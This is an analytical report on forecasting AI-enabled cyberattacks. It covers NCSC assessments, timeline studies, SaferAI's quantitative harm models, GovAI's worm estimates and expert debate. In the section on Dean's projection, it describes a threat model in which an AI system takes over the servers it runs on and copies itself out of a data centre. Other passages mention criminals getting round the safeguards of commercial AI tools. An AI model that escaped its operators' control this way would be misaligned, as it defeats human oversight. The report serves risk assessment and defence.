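| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

On this scale, a "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not, and about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. One surprise is therefore not enough to show that the forecaster was wrong. A fair check needs many forecasts. For example, of 20 events that the NCSC calls "highly likely", about 16 to 18 should occur.

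The scale works only if the exact words reach the reader. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that, by 2028, criminals or states would hit critical national infrastructure with ransomware that uses AI-powered malware. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported the phrase accurately, but the title that people see when they share the article is "AI malware likely to hit UK infrastructure by 2028". On the NCSC's scale, dropping "highly" lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and gives no probability.

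### Scenarios on a timeline

A timeline needs a reason for each date, and *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (Aksela, Marchal and colleagues, 2022) gives its reasons in unusual detail. The researchers worked for the security company WithSecure, and the Finnish communications agency Traficom published their study in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. For each use of AI, they considered whether the technology was ready, whether attackers could get suitable training data and skills, and whether attackers would have a motive to use it. They then sorted the uses into three periods: within two years, two to five years, and more than five years.

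Aksela and colleagues placed impersonation and personalised phishing in the earliest period because social media offered plenty of data about people, and attackers could adapt models that companies already used for chatbots and advertising. They placed finding vulnerabilities and automating campaigns in the middle period because good data on computer systems and network traffic was scarce. They added that vulnerability discovery might come sooner, since defenders were working on it too.

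They expected AI to be more than five years away from planning and adapting a whole attack. They assumed the model would sit inside the malware on a victim's computer, where it would be too large to run unnoticed and could not learn by trial and error without being detected. They also thought AI generators struggled with strict formats such as computer code.

The NCSC's assessment to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), gives each scenario a date and a probability. O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI will be a routine part of hacking by states such as Russia and China by 2028. The NCSC expects AI mostly to make familiar techniques faster and let attackers use them more widely, with people still running most attacks. According to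 Constantin, it also considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and highly likely to intend to.

How likely a forecast is depends partly on how much has to happen for it to come true. The ransomware forecast requires only one attack on critical infrastructure in which the malware uses AI, and it sets no minimum for how much the AI contributes. Attackers already target such infrastructure. An attempt to disrupt Poland's energy grid in December 2025 could have cut power to 500,000 people, according to the NCSC. About two thirds of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used its model to develop malicious software. A ransomware attack could easily combine this use of AI with an infrastructure target without any further progress in AI, so a probability of 80–90% seems reasonable, and even a little cautious.

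According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a page from a British defence think tank, the NCSC also thinks that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale". It would take more than one attack for this forecast to come true, so its lower probability doesn't mean that the NCSC is less worried about old technology.

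"By 2028" is also ambiguous. It could mean by the start of 2028, 14 months after the November 2026 assessment, or by the end of that year, 26 months after it. The phrase "within two years" in the NCSC's announcement suggests a date near the end of 2028.

### Capability and the line a scenario needs

The most ambitious charts project the date when capability will cross a threshold. Dean made such a projection in April 2025 for the chance that an AI system would take control of the servers it runs on.

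Dean began with Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks that took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours to solve. Dean fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores and projected that the best model inside a leading American company would score 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. The model could submit ten answers per task but could not cost more than a person doing the same work.

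Dean next converted the scores into a "hacking horizon", a 50% time horizon based on how long a top team of five would take instead of a single expert. Competition organisers make sure their puzzles have a solution, but on a real target a team might try about five approaches before one worked. Dean therefore divided the puzzle times by five, so solving every puzzle, including the 25-hour ones, corresponds to a horizon of five hours.

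The line came from a January 2025 poll in which Dean asked ten workshop participants how long a horizon an AI system would need to take over its own servers in a data centre built to resist RAND's level 4 attackers. Their combined answer was about 271 days, which Dean treated as roughly a year, or 3,000 hours of work. The projected horizon reaches the line in October 2027.

A perfect Cybench score thus corresponds to five hours on this chart, and the scenario requires 600 times as much. A test score is evidence of how a model performs on certain tasks under certain conditions, while a scenario also requires an attacker to choose a target, get in, avoid detection, and turn the access into money or damage. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench but had no success against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

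Dean's projection closes most of that 600-fold gap by assuming that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors in 2027. From December 2024 to December 2026, the projected horizon doubles about every five months, close to the 4.7 months that AISI later measured for its own tasks. By autumn 2027, it is doubling about every two weeks. If it instead kept doubling every 4.7 months from five hours in December 2026, it would reach 3,000 hours in mid-2030. The October 2027 date therefore depends more on the assumed acceleration than on the polled line.

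Dean also adjusted the results for defences. The horizon projected for the fictional Chinese company in December 2027 would imply a 50% chance that its AI could copy itself out of the data centre. Dean lowered this to 10% because the company would by then have the strongest level of security. This adjustment is also a judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

### A worked crossing date

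The calculation behind such a date is short. If a horizon grows exponentially, the wait until it reaches a line is:

months = doubling time × log₂(line ÷ current horizon)

For example, if a trend now stands at 3 hours and a scenario line is at 20 hours, the trend must grow by a factor of 6.67, or 2.74 doublings, to reach the line. How long this takes depends on which published doubling time applies, and these vary mainly with the models that researchers include.

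| Doubling time | Months until the trend reaches 20 hours |
|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 13 |
| 5.7 months | 16 |
| 8 months | 22 |
| 9.8 months | 27 |

The starting point can matter even more. From the 10.5-hour horizon that GPT-5.3 Codex reached with a larger token budget, the wait is only four to nine months. If the scenario needs an 80% success rate instead of 50%, a model with a 3-hour horizon at 50% might have a horizon of only 69 minutes at 80%, and the wait would be 19 to 40 months. Readers can't see any of these choices in a chart that gives a single crossing month with no range.

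Real models have already progressed faster than this example projects. Lyptus measured a time horizon of about three hours for the best models of February 2026, and AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated corporate attack, would take a person 20 hours. Counting from February, the table projects that models would reach a 20-hour horizon between March 2027 and May 2028. By May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

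The trend may have been wrong by less than a year. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, 50 times the budget behind the three-hour figure, and The Last Ones may be easier than a typical 20-hour task. Mythos Preview was also far above the trend on other tests. Still, the usual doubling times would have seemed to support telling a company in February that it had at least a year before a model could do this, and that advice would have been badly wrong.

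### How the dated forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check several forecasts against events up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aksela and colleagues: AI impersonation and phishing | By December 2024 | On time |
| Aksela and colleagues: AI gathers information about targets | December 2024 to December 2027 | Early, in use by January 2024 |
| Aksela and colleagues: AI finds vulnerabilities | December 2024 to December 2027 | On time |
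| Aksela and colleagues: AI plans and adapts an attack | After December 2027 | Early, from autumn 2025 |
| NCSC, 2024: advanced uses of AI | Unlikely before 2025 | Correct |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely to 2027 | Nearly achieved in tests, but not confirmed in the wild |
| Dean: perfect Cybench score | December 2026 | Roughly on time |
| Dean: five-hour hacking horizon | December 2026 | Probably early, by about May 2026 |

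Aksela and colleagues were right about the early stages of an attack. Their largest error was expecting AI to take on planning only after 2027. In the espionage campaign of autumn 2025, AI was already exploring networks and deciding what to examine next. The obstacles they described were real, but attackers avoided them by running the model outside the victim's network and having it send commands in. The attackers do not seem to have needed malware that carries its own model, and neither Anthropic's account of that campaign nor the NCSC's account of the attacks in autumn 2026 describes any. Aksela and colleagues also expected conventional attacks to become obsolete, which has not happened. Constantin reports that in the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

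The NCSC's 2024 table is harder to score because it forecast how much AI would help attackers, and few experiments measured that. The forecast of "no uplift" for less-skilled attackers moving through a network fits RAND's trial, which found little measurable benefit from chatbots and ended when the forecast period did. The forecast of "minimal uplift" for states looks too low after the espionage campaign, although nobody knows how the same group would have done without AI.

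Both early NCSC assessments overestimated how much specialist work attackers would need. In 2024 the NCSC expected sophisticated uses to need high-quality training data and expertise in both AI and hacking. In 2025 it linked better zero-day discovery to skilled groups that could adapt models or build their own. The models that found zero-days in 2026 were general-purpose, and Kimi K3.1 Pro needed no modification before it attacked AISI's networks.

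Some of the NCSC's 2025 judgements were very good. It thought it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would work on getting round the safeguards of commercial AI tools for penetration testing and sell the results as a service, and it warned that "technical surprise is likely". Eighteen months later it reported a marked rise in attacks that used agent software built for authorised testing, with some attackers buying model access from illegal resellers.

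The nearest evidence for testing Dean's Cybench forecast comes from GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, which solved 94% of the challenges at just over a dollar each. The match is close, though Dean's figure was for a company's internal model and allowed more submissions. The hacking horizon is harder to compare. Dean converts it to person-hours by multiplying by the five team members, so five hours becomes 25 person-hours. Mythos Preview came close to that by completing a 20-hour attack in six of ten attempts. But the attack was on one simulated network without defenders, which cannot establish a horizon across all hacking tasks, so "early" is only the more probable reading. Dean's most dramatic numbers are for 2027 and remain untested.

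The NCSC's latest forecast may need revising soon. It said attackers would mainly speed up existing techniques. Four weeks later, on 1 December 2026, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two positions are compatible, because criminals may keep using simple methods long after better ones exist. But the forecast runs to 2028, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so attackers could have similar capabilities before the forecast period ends.

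### How the charts can mislead

A line on a chart looks like a measurement even when someone has placed it by judgement. Dean's line is based on an answer from ten people, roughly converted into hours. At 24 hours a day, 271 days is about 6,500 hours, more than twice the 3,000 that Dean used. Using the higher figure delays the crossing by about two weeks if the horizon doubles every two weeks, and by more than six months if it doubles every 5.7 months. A chart should therefore show a band of plausible requirements, labelled with who chose them.

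Logarithmic axes make errors in an attack's estimated length look small, because 20 and 40 hours are only as far apart as 10 and 20 minutes. If the line for a 40-hour attack is drawn at 20 hours, it looks only slightly out of place, but the trend crosses it a whole doubling time too early, which is five to ten months on the published estimates. Because the trend line is straight, readers are also tempted to extend it well past the longest task anyone has tested.

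Most capability charts leave out defenders, although their work can move the line. In 2025 the NCSC warned that critical systems might become more vulnerable by 2027, but only if security measures lagged or stayed the same. O'Sullivan reports that the British government has since announced £60 million for the first phase of a system of defensive AI agents and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy. In the illustration above, a trend that doubles every 5.7 months reaches a fixed 20-hour line in 16 months. If better defences doubled the difficulty of the attack every year, the trend would need about 30 months, and if they doubled it every 5.7 months, the trend would never reach the line.

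A single line also hides differences in the success rates that attackers need. On the curve that METR fits to its results, with a steepness of 1, a model with a 3-hour horizon has about a 6% chance of completing a 20-hour task. That is too low for a group that wants to shut down one particular power station. But a ransomware gang that can try the same kind of attack on 100 similar companies might expect about six successes, if it can tolerate the failures and they don't lead the police to it. For the gang, the attack is practical 13 to 27 months before the trend on the chart reaches the line.

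## Numerical models of attack risk

A scenario chart can show that an attack is becoming practical without showing how much harm it would do. So some researchers estimate the harm directly, as an amount of money per year or as the chance of losses above a stated sum. In their models, AI raises the expected damage from most kinds of cyberattack. But the estimates are so uncertain that the main group producing them advises against using the exact figures to make decisions.

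### Why some researchers want more than a threshold

A capability threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, which is useful for triggering safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the French risk-management non-profit SaferAI, objects that a company that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough. It also objects that companies tend to test each capability separately, although two modest capabilities may be dangerous together.

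Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, make a similar case in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They found only a few numbers in companies' thresholds. The AI developer Magic looks for a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI suggested in an early version of its framework that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but later dropped this measure for unknown reasons.

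In SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) take aviation as a model. They note that US regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They also argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the mismatch needs an explanation, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome.

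This works for a tenfold rise, but noise could easily hide a twofold one. For example, in surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment halved from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

### How expected harm adds up

SaferAI's models are built on one multiplication:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. That gives 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $10 million of damage. AI then raises each factor a little.

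| Factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 1.4 | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | 1.1 | $220,000 |
| Expected harm | $10 million | 2.77 | $27.7 million |

No single factor rises by more than 50%, but expected harm nearly triples. A tester who measured only the success rate would find a 40% increase and miss most of the growth in expected harm.

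Errors compound in the same way. If each of the four multipliers is 20% too high, the true figure is about $13.4 million, and most of the apparent increase disappears. The range is wider if each multiplier could be anywhere from half to double its estimate. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and a comparable range for the total is a quarter of the estimate to four times it, or about $7 million to $111 million. If all four multipliers are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 16.

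### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method. They kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI, and removed near-duplicates. The attacker levels below are RAND's and run from hobbyists at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5.

| Attacker level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing to redirect payments | Small and medium-sized businesses |
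| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data |
| 2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| 3 | Denial of service | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies |
| 3 | Ransomware | A small or medium-sized company |
| 3 | Ransomware | A large company |
| 4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity distributor |
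| 4 | Sabotage | A large electricity company serving several US states |
| 5 | Espionage | A large defence contractor |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. Comparing the scenarios within each pair is meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers attack bigger and better-defended targets.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the harm assuming AI gives attackers negligible help. They drew on police, government and industry figures, and an outside expert reviewed each model. In the scenario where ransomware groups target smaller companies, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The total harm is about $102 million a year.

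The 6.4% chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. The researchers gave the attackers a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running their software, 70% of gaining more permissions, 65% of moving through the network and 80% of completing the final encryption. Together, these five steps give an 11% chance of success, and the remaining ones, such as copying the data out, reduce it to 6.4%. The damage figure combines $650,000 in recovery costs with an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each.

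Murray and colleagues checked these numbers against a known total. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they estimate to be doing the same work earned as much per person as these groups, ransoms would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The match is reassuring, but it covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up about 80% of the estimated damage.

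### From benchmark scores to estimates

To add AI to the risk models, the researchers used two benchmarks as indicators of what attackers could do with it: Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, a set of more than 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking.

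The link between task and factor is sometimes weak. The researchers tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but they acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

The human estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. For each question, they each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. One scenario required 50 such answers from each person, so the nine experts covered only the ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

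For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates instead of the experts. They gave it five roles, such as network defender and malware analyst, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They also had it estimate the scenario that the human experts had covered. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

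A computer simulation then combined the experts' answers. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, multiplied the values, and repeated this many thousands of times. This produced a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

### What the models found

The AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by low-skilled attackers had the largest increase over its baseline. The estimates rose significantly further with AI that could solve every benchmark task.

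Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The AI estimators' explanation was that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the estimators often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

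No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios. The researchers compared the factors using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the invented example above, this method attributes about 40% of the growth to extra attempts, 33% to the higher success rate, 18% to extra attackers and 9% to greater damage. In SaferAI's models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The AI estimators predicted that attackers would limit their attempts because more attempts raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. There was no clear sign that AI let ransomware groups target larger companies, and the evidence on infrastructure was mixed.

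The uncertainty is much larger than most of these differences. For ransomware against smaller companies, the AI estimators' answers gave these annual totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

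Better AI nearly doubles the most likely value, but the high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. The $103 million and the $102 million baseline are calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the most likely value of a lopsided spread, well below its average. The human experts expected much larger increases than the AI estimators did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

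### How far to trust the numbers

Drawing thousands of values produces a smooth curve but adds no new information. The curve is still based on the opinions of nine people or, for eight scenarios, on one AI model playing five roles. The five roles are likely to share the model's mistakes, and their answers varied less than the human experts' answers. The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave an estimate for the case with AI that was a third of it.

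Murray and colleagues reply that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in crime, and that the nuclear industry also relies on structured expert judgement. Trials with human users would be better evidence, but they are expensive, can't realistically include the most capable states, and measure only models that already exist. The researchers call their results illustrative and recommend using them for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. They also argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. In the human discussion, experts disagreed about whether newcomers to ransomware lack technical skill or acceptance by an established group. AI can supply only the skill, and one such group had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

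Later trials could replace some of the guesses. The AI estimators put the most likely chance of getting into a smaller company at 66% with the AI of October 2025, up from 60% without it. In the 2026 trial by Yu and colleagues, most people with an AI agent reached the internal network, while few without one did. The settings differ too much to compare directly, but the trial suggests that agents help far more when people would usually fail than when they already succeed most of the time.

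Another common objection is that such models multiply factors as if they were independent. Suppose that an attack has two steps, and each works against half of all companies. Multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps work against the same badly secured half, the true figure is 50%. SaferAI's models avoid this mistake because the researchers asked for the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. In this example, the second answer would be 100%, which gives the correct product of 50%.

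The four main factors can still depend on each other. In the invented example, AI brings in 20 new attackers, and the multiplication assumes that they succeed as often as the original 100. If the new attackers succeed only 2% of the time while the original ones succeed 7% of the time, the harm is $24.4 million instead of $27.7 million. Misjudgements that affect several factors at once are more serious. Someone who overestimates how well puzzle-solving carries over to real attacks will probably set every multiplier too high. The simulation partly allows for this, since it takes all the values in one run from the same expert, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts make.

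The benchmarks are also becoming outdated, and the estimates can't rise any further once a model solves every task. The researchers wanted tests that no model had come close to completing, and in October 2025 the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. By the following spring, GPT-5.5 had nearly saturated Cybench. Current BountyBench scores might leave more room for improvement, but GPT-6 Astra's zero-days in a modern browser suggest that models can now solve many BountyBench tasks.

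Even before saturation, a model's score gave only a rough position on the difficulty scale. OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, some easy and some hard. The researchers added up their difficulty ranks and treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, most of which it had failed.

Murray and colleagues' methodology paper presents benchmarks as only one kind of indicator, so a harder test could replace Cybench without changing the models' structure. However, the experts would have to answer all the questions again, which takes weeks or months, and by then the replacement could be out of date too.

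SaferAI also left out safeguards and improvements in defence, assuming that determined attackers can get unrestricted access to AI and that attackers adopt it faster than defenders. The researchers suggest adding the chance of access as another factor. If the attackers in the invented example had a 50% chance of getting an unrestricted model, the expected harm would be about $18.9 million, halfway between the two totals. For abilities that open-weight models already have, the chance of access is close to 100%.

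### A network for phishing

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, and Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to define thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with several possible states. Arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. When new evidence changes one probability, a program updates the rest.

The Berkeley researchers sketch a network for phishing, in which the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its variables include how well AI writes, how credible the message is, who is attacking, how well email filters work and how fast defenders adapt. They don't assign probabilities, but some of their evidence illustrates how the network would work. In one experiment they cite, AI-written personalised emails got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary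 phishing.

Suppose that 20% of malicious emails are as good as the personalised ones, and that filters stop 90% of all malicious emails. About 2% of the emails sent then succeed. If AI raises the share of good emails to 70%, about 4.1% succeed. But good emails may also be harder to filter. If filters stop only 80% of the good emails, 7.9% succeed. The network represents this dependence with an extra arrow from the quality of the email to the filter's success rate. With the same 70% share of good emails, filters that stopped 97% of all malicious emails would reduce the success rate to 1.2%.

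The network also lets users infer the likely causes of an outcome. If filtering is equally effective against all emails, good emails make up 70% of the malicious emails that reach employees but 91% of those that succeed. An investigator who learned that an attack had succeeded could therefore be fairly confident that the email was a good one.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a standard way to turn test results into such probabilities. The sample threshold they start from, a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", is as vague as the ones they criticise. They also note that SaferAI's networks are simplified, because each step of an attack either succeeds or fails. Their own proposal is more flexible, but it is a research plan without a tested model.

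### What a probabilistic threshold would look like

The methodology paper gives an example of the kind of statement its method is meant to support: if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, then with 90% confidence, the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could turn this into a rule, for example by forbidding a company to release a model with more than a 2% chance of adding over $1 billion a year in damage.

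Such a rule can distinguish between models with the same expected harm. Suppose one model is certain to add $100 million of harm a year, while another has a 95% chance of adding nothing and a 5% chance of adding $2 billion. Both add $100 million on average, but only the second breaks the rule.

A rule like this could not be reliably enforced using SaferAI's current models, because their ranges describe uncertainty about average yearly harm, not the difference between a normal year and a disastrous one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme losses need separate modelling and are hard to estimate by intuition. Choosing the 2% and the $1 billion is also a political decision, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a societal challenge rather than a statistical one.

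### AI-assisted computer worms

The research organisation GovAI has modelled one kind of extreme loss in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The paper focuses on worms that destroy or lock data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused damage around the world in 2017.

GovAI's model has three main factors: whether attackers can build such a worm, whether they are willing to release it, and how much damage it would do. The main obstacle is developing a rare and powerful type of exploit for widely used software. The model's estimates draw on past cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. GovAI concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop this type of exploit, the added damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

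When survey respondents assumed that this ability would be widely available in 2026, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

These estimates are conditional, so they don't include the probability that AI will provide the ability. They also depend heavily on rare events. For example, if the annual chance of a $10 billion worm rose from 3% to 9%, the expected damage would rise by at least $600 million a year, but most years would still have no such worm. A single year without one would therefore be weak evidence against the model.

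GovAI warns that its sample was small and its evidence fragmentary. But unlike SaferAI, it ties its estimate to one ability that companies could test for, and it concludes only that they should do so and consider safeguards if they find the ability. The experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

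## The disagreement over how fast the threat is growing

Numerical models of attack risk depend on judgements about how attackers will use AI, and security specialists disagree about these. Some expect the threat to increase sharply within months. Others think that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, that tests of models are a poor guide to risk, or that the warnings repeat thirty years of failed predictions. Some of these positions concern what models can do and others concern what attackers are doing now, so they conflict less than they appear to. The remaining disagreements are about how attackers and defenders will respond to the new models.

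### A step change within months

Six leaders of cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries signed the US National Security Agency's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) on 22 June. They thought the leading models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They argued that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so slow patching becomes more dangerous even if attackers invent nothing new. Most of their advice was ordinary, such as taking systems offline if they don't need to be online, replacing unsupported software and rehearsing for a breach. They acknowledged that these steps were not new but called them urgent.

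The statement has held up well as a forecast of capability, since GPT-6 Astra was finding zero-days by itself less than three months later. But it gives no number or date for a rise in attacks, so it is too vague to score as a forecast of damage. Martin noted in September that the nature of the promised transformation remained unclear.

On 27 August more than 100 companies and other organisations warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026). The signatories of the open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large banks and SpecterOps, the firm that helped build Zero Energy. They argue that hospitals, water plants and power grids depend on systems with years of accumulated weaknesses, and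 that their security teams have long lacked staff and tools, according to a summary by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *百余家科技巨头联名警告：防御AI网络攻击时间窗口有限*). In their view, AI will make attacks on these systems more common and more complex, but it also gives defenders a new way to repair the systems if they act first.

The signatories asked governments to pay for defending essential services, and asked AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. They set no timetable and pledged no money. Many of them sell AI or security products and would profit from the spending they recommend, so their warning needs support from people with no financial stake in it.

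The NCSC, which has no commercial interest in the question, provided some of that support in its 1 December post on the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the post at length. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet two official security standards. It expected open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027. It told organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

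The NCSC also cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and it thought such attacks would probably be detectable. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar argument in November. Martin reports that Horne saw a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, and "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

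### Familiar attacks, faster and cheaper

The Washington think tank CSIS responded to the April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview with *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which calls fears of AI-driven attacks "understandable, but misplaced". It cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but notes that most of them used existing techniques. Attackers used no malware in 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025. Another firm, Palo Alto Networks, found that identity weaknesses, such as stolen logins, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations, which makes them a more common problem than AI-built zero-days.

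CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most. The best state hackers could already do most of what AI offers, while novices often can't recognise its mistakes. Two ransomware programs shared the same encryption flaws because both came from the same AI tool. Moderately skilled groups know enough to check the output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. In 2025 and 2026, one capable operator breached nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. The operator directed every stage, while the tools automated reconnaissance across hundreds of servers.

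The 89% figure is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. If CrowdStrike counts every attack by a group that uses AI, the total rises whenever an existing group adopts AI, even if the group attacks no more often. CSIS's reassurance about zero-days depended partly on Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected companies. CSIS added "for now", and that qualification matters much more now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as the later Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

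Adrian Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for security staff, attributes the slow change in attackers' methods to their motives. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that criminals want easy money, do no more work than they must, and can still make plenty from flaws that are years old. Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of zero-days by September. The article also reviews Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, on which Mythos and GPT-6 Astra had reliably taken over a test network. Sanabria objects that the results left out costs, since even a five-figure bill might discourage attackers, at least until open-weight models can reliably complete an attack.

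AISI later reported costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run and about $42 for each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro, which weakens the objection about cost. These figures cover only the use of the model, not the work of choosing a victim or collecting the money, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far from reliable. But Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job, so a fairly modest improvement in open-weight models could bring this position into line with that of the Five Eyes.

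### Capability is only part of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two Cisco researchers, make a more general objection in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the harm. Choosing a capability and measuring it completes the first step and some of the second. Whether attackers use the capability also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise and helps them avoid defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people can carry out attacks.

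Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails cheaply. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the argument that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincingly AI writes would measure the wrong skill.

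They see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool AI systems. A 2013 paper in the field has more than 18,000 citations, yet they found no documented case of attackers using the technique it inspired to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera generally do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

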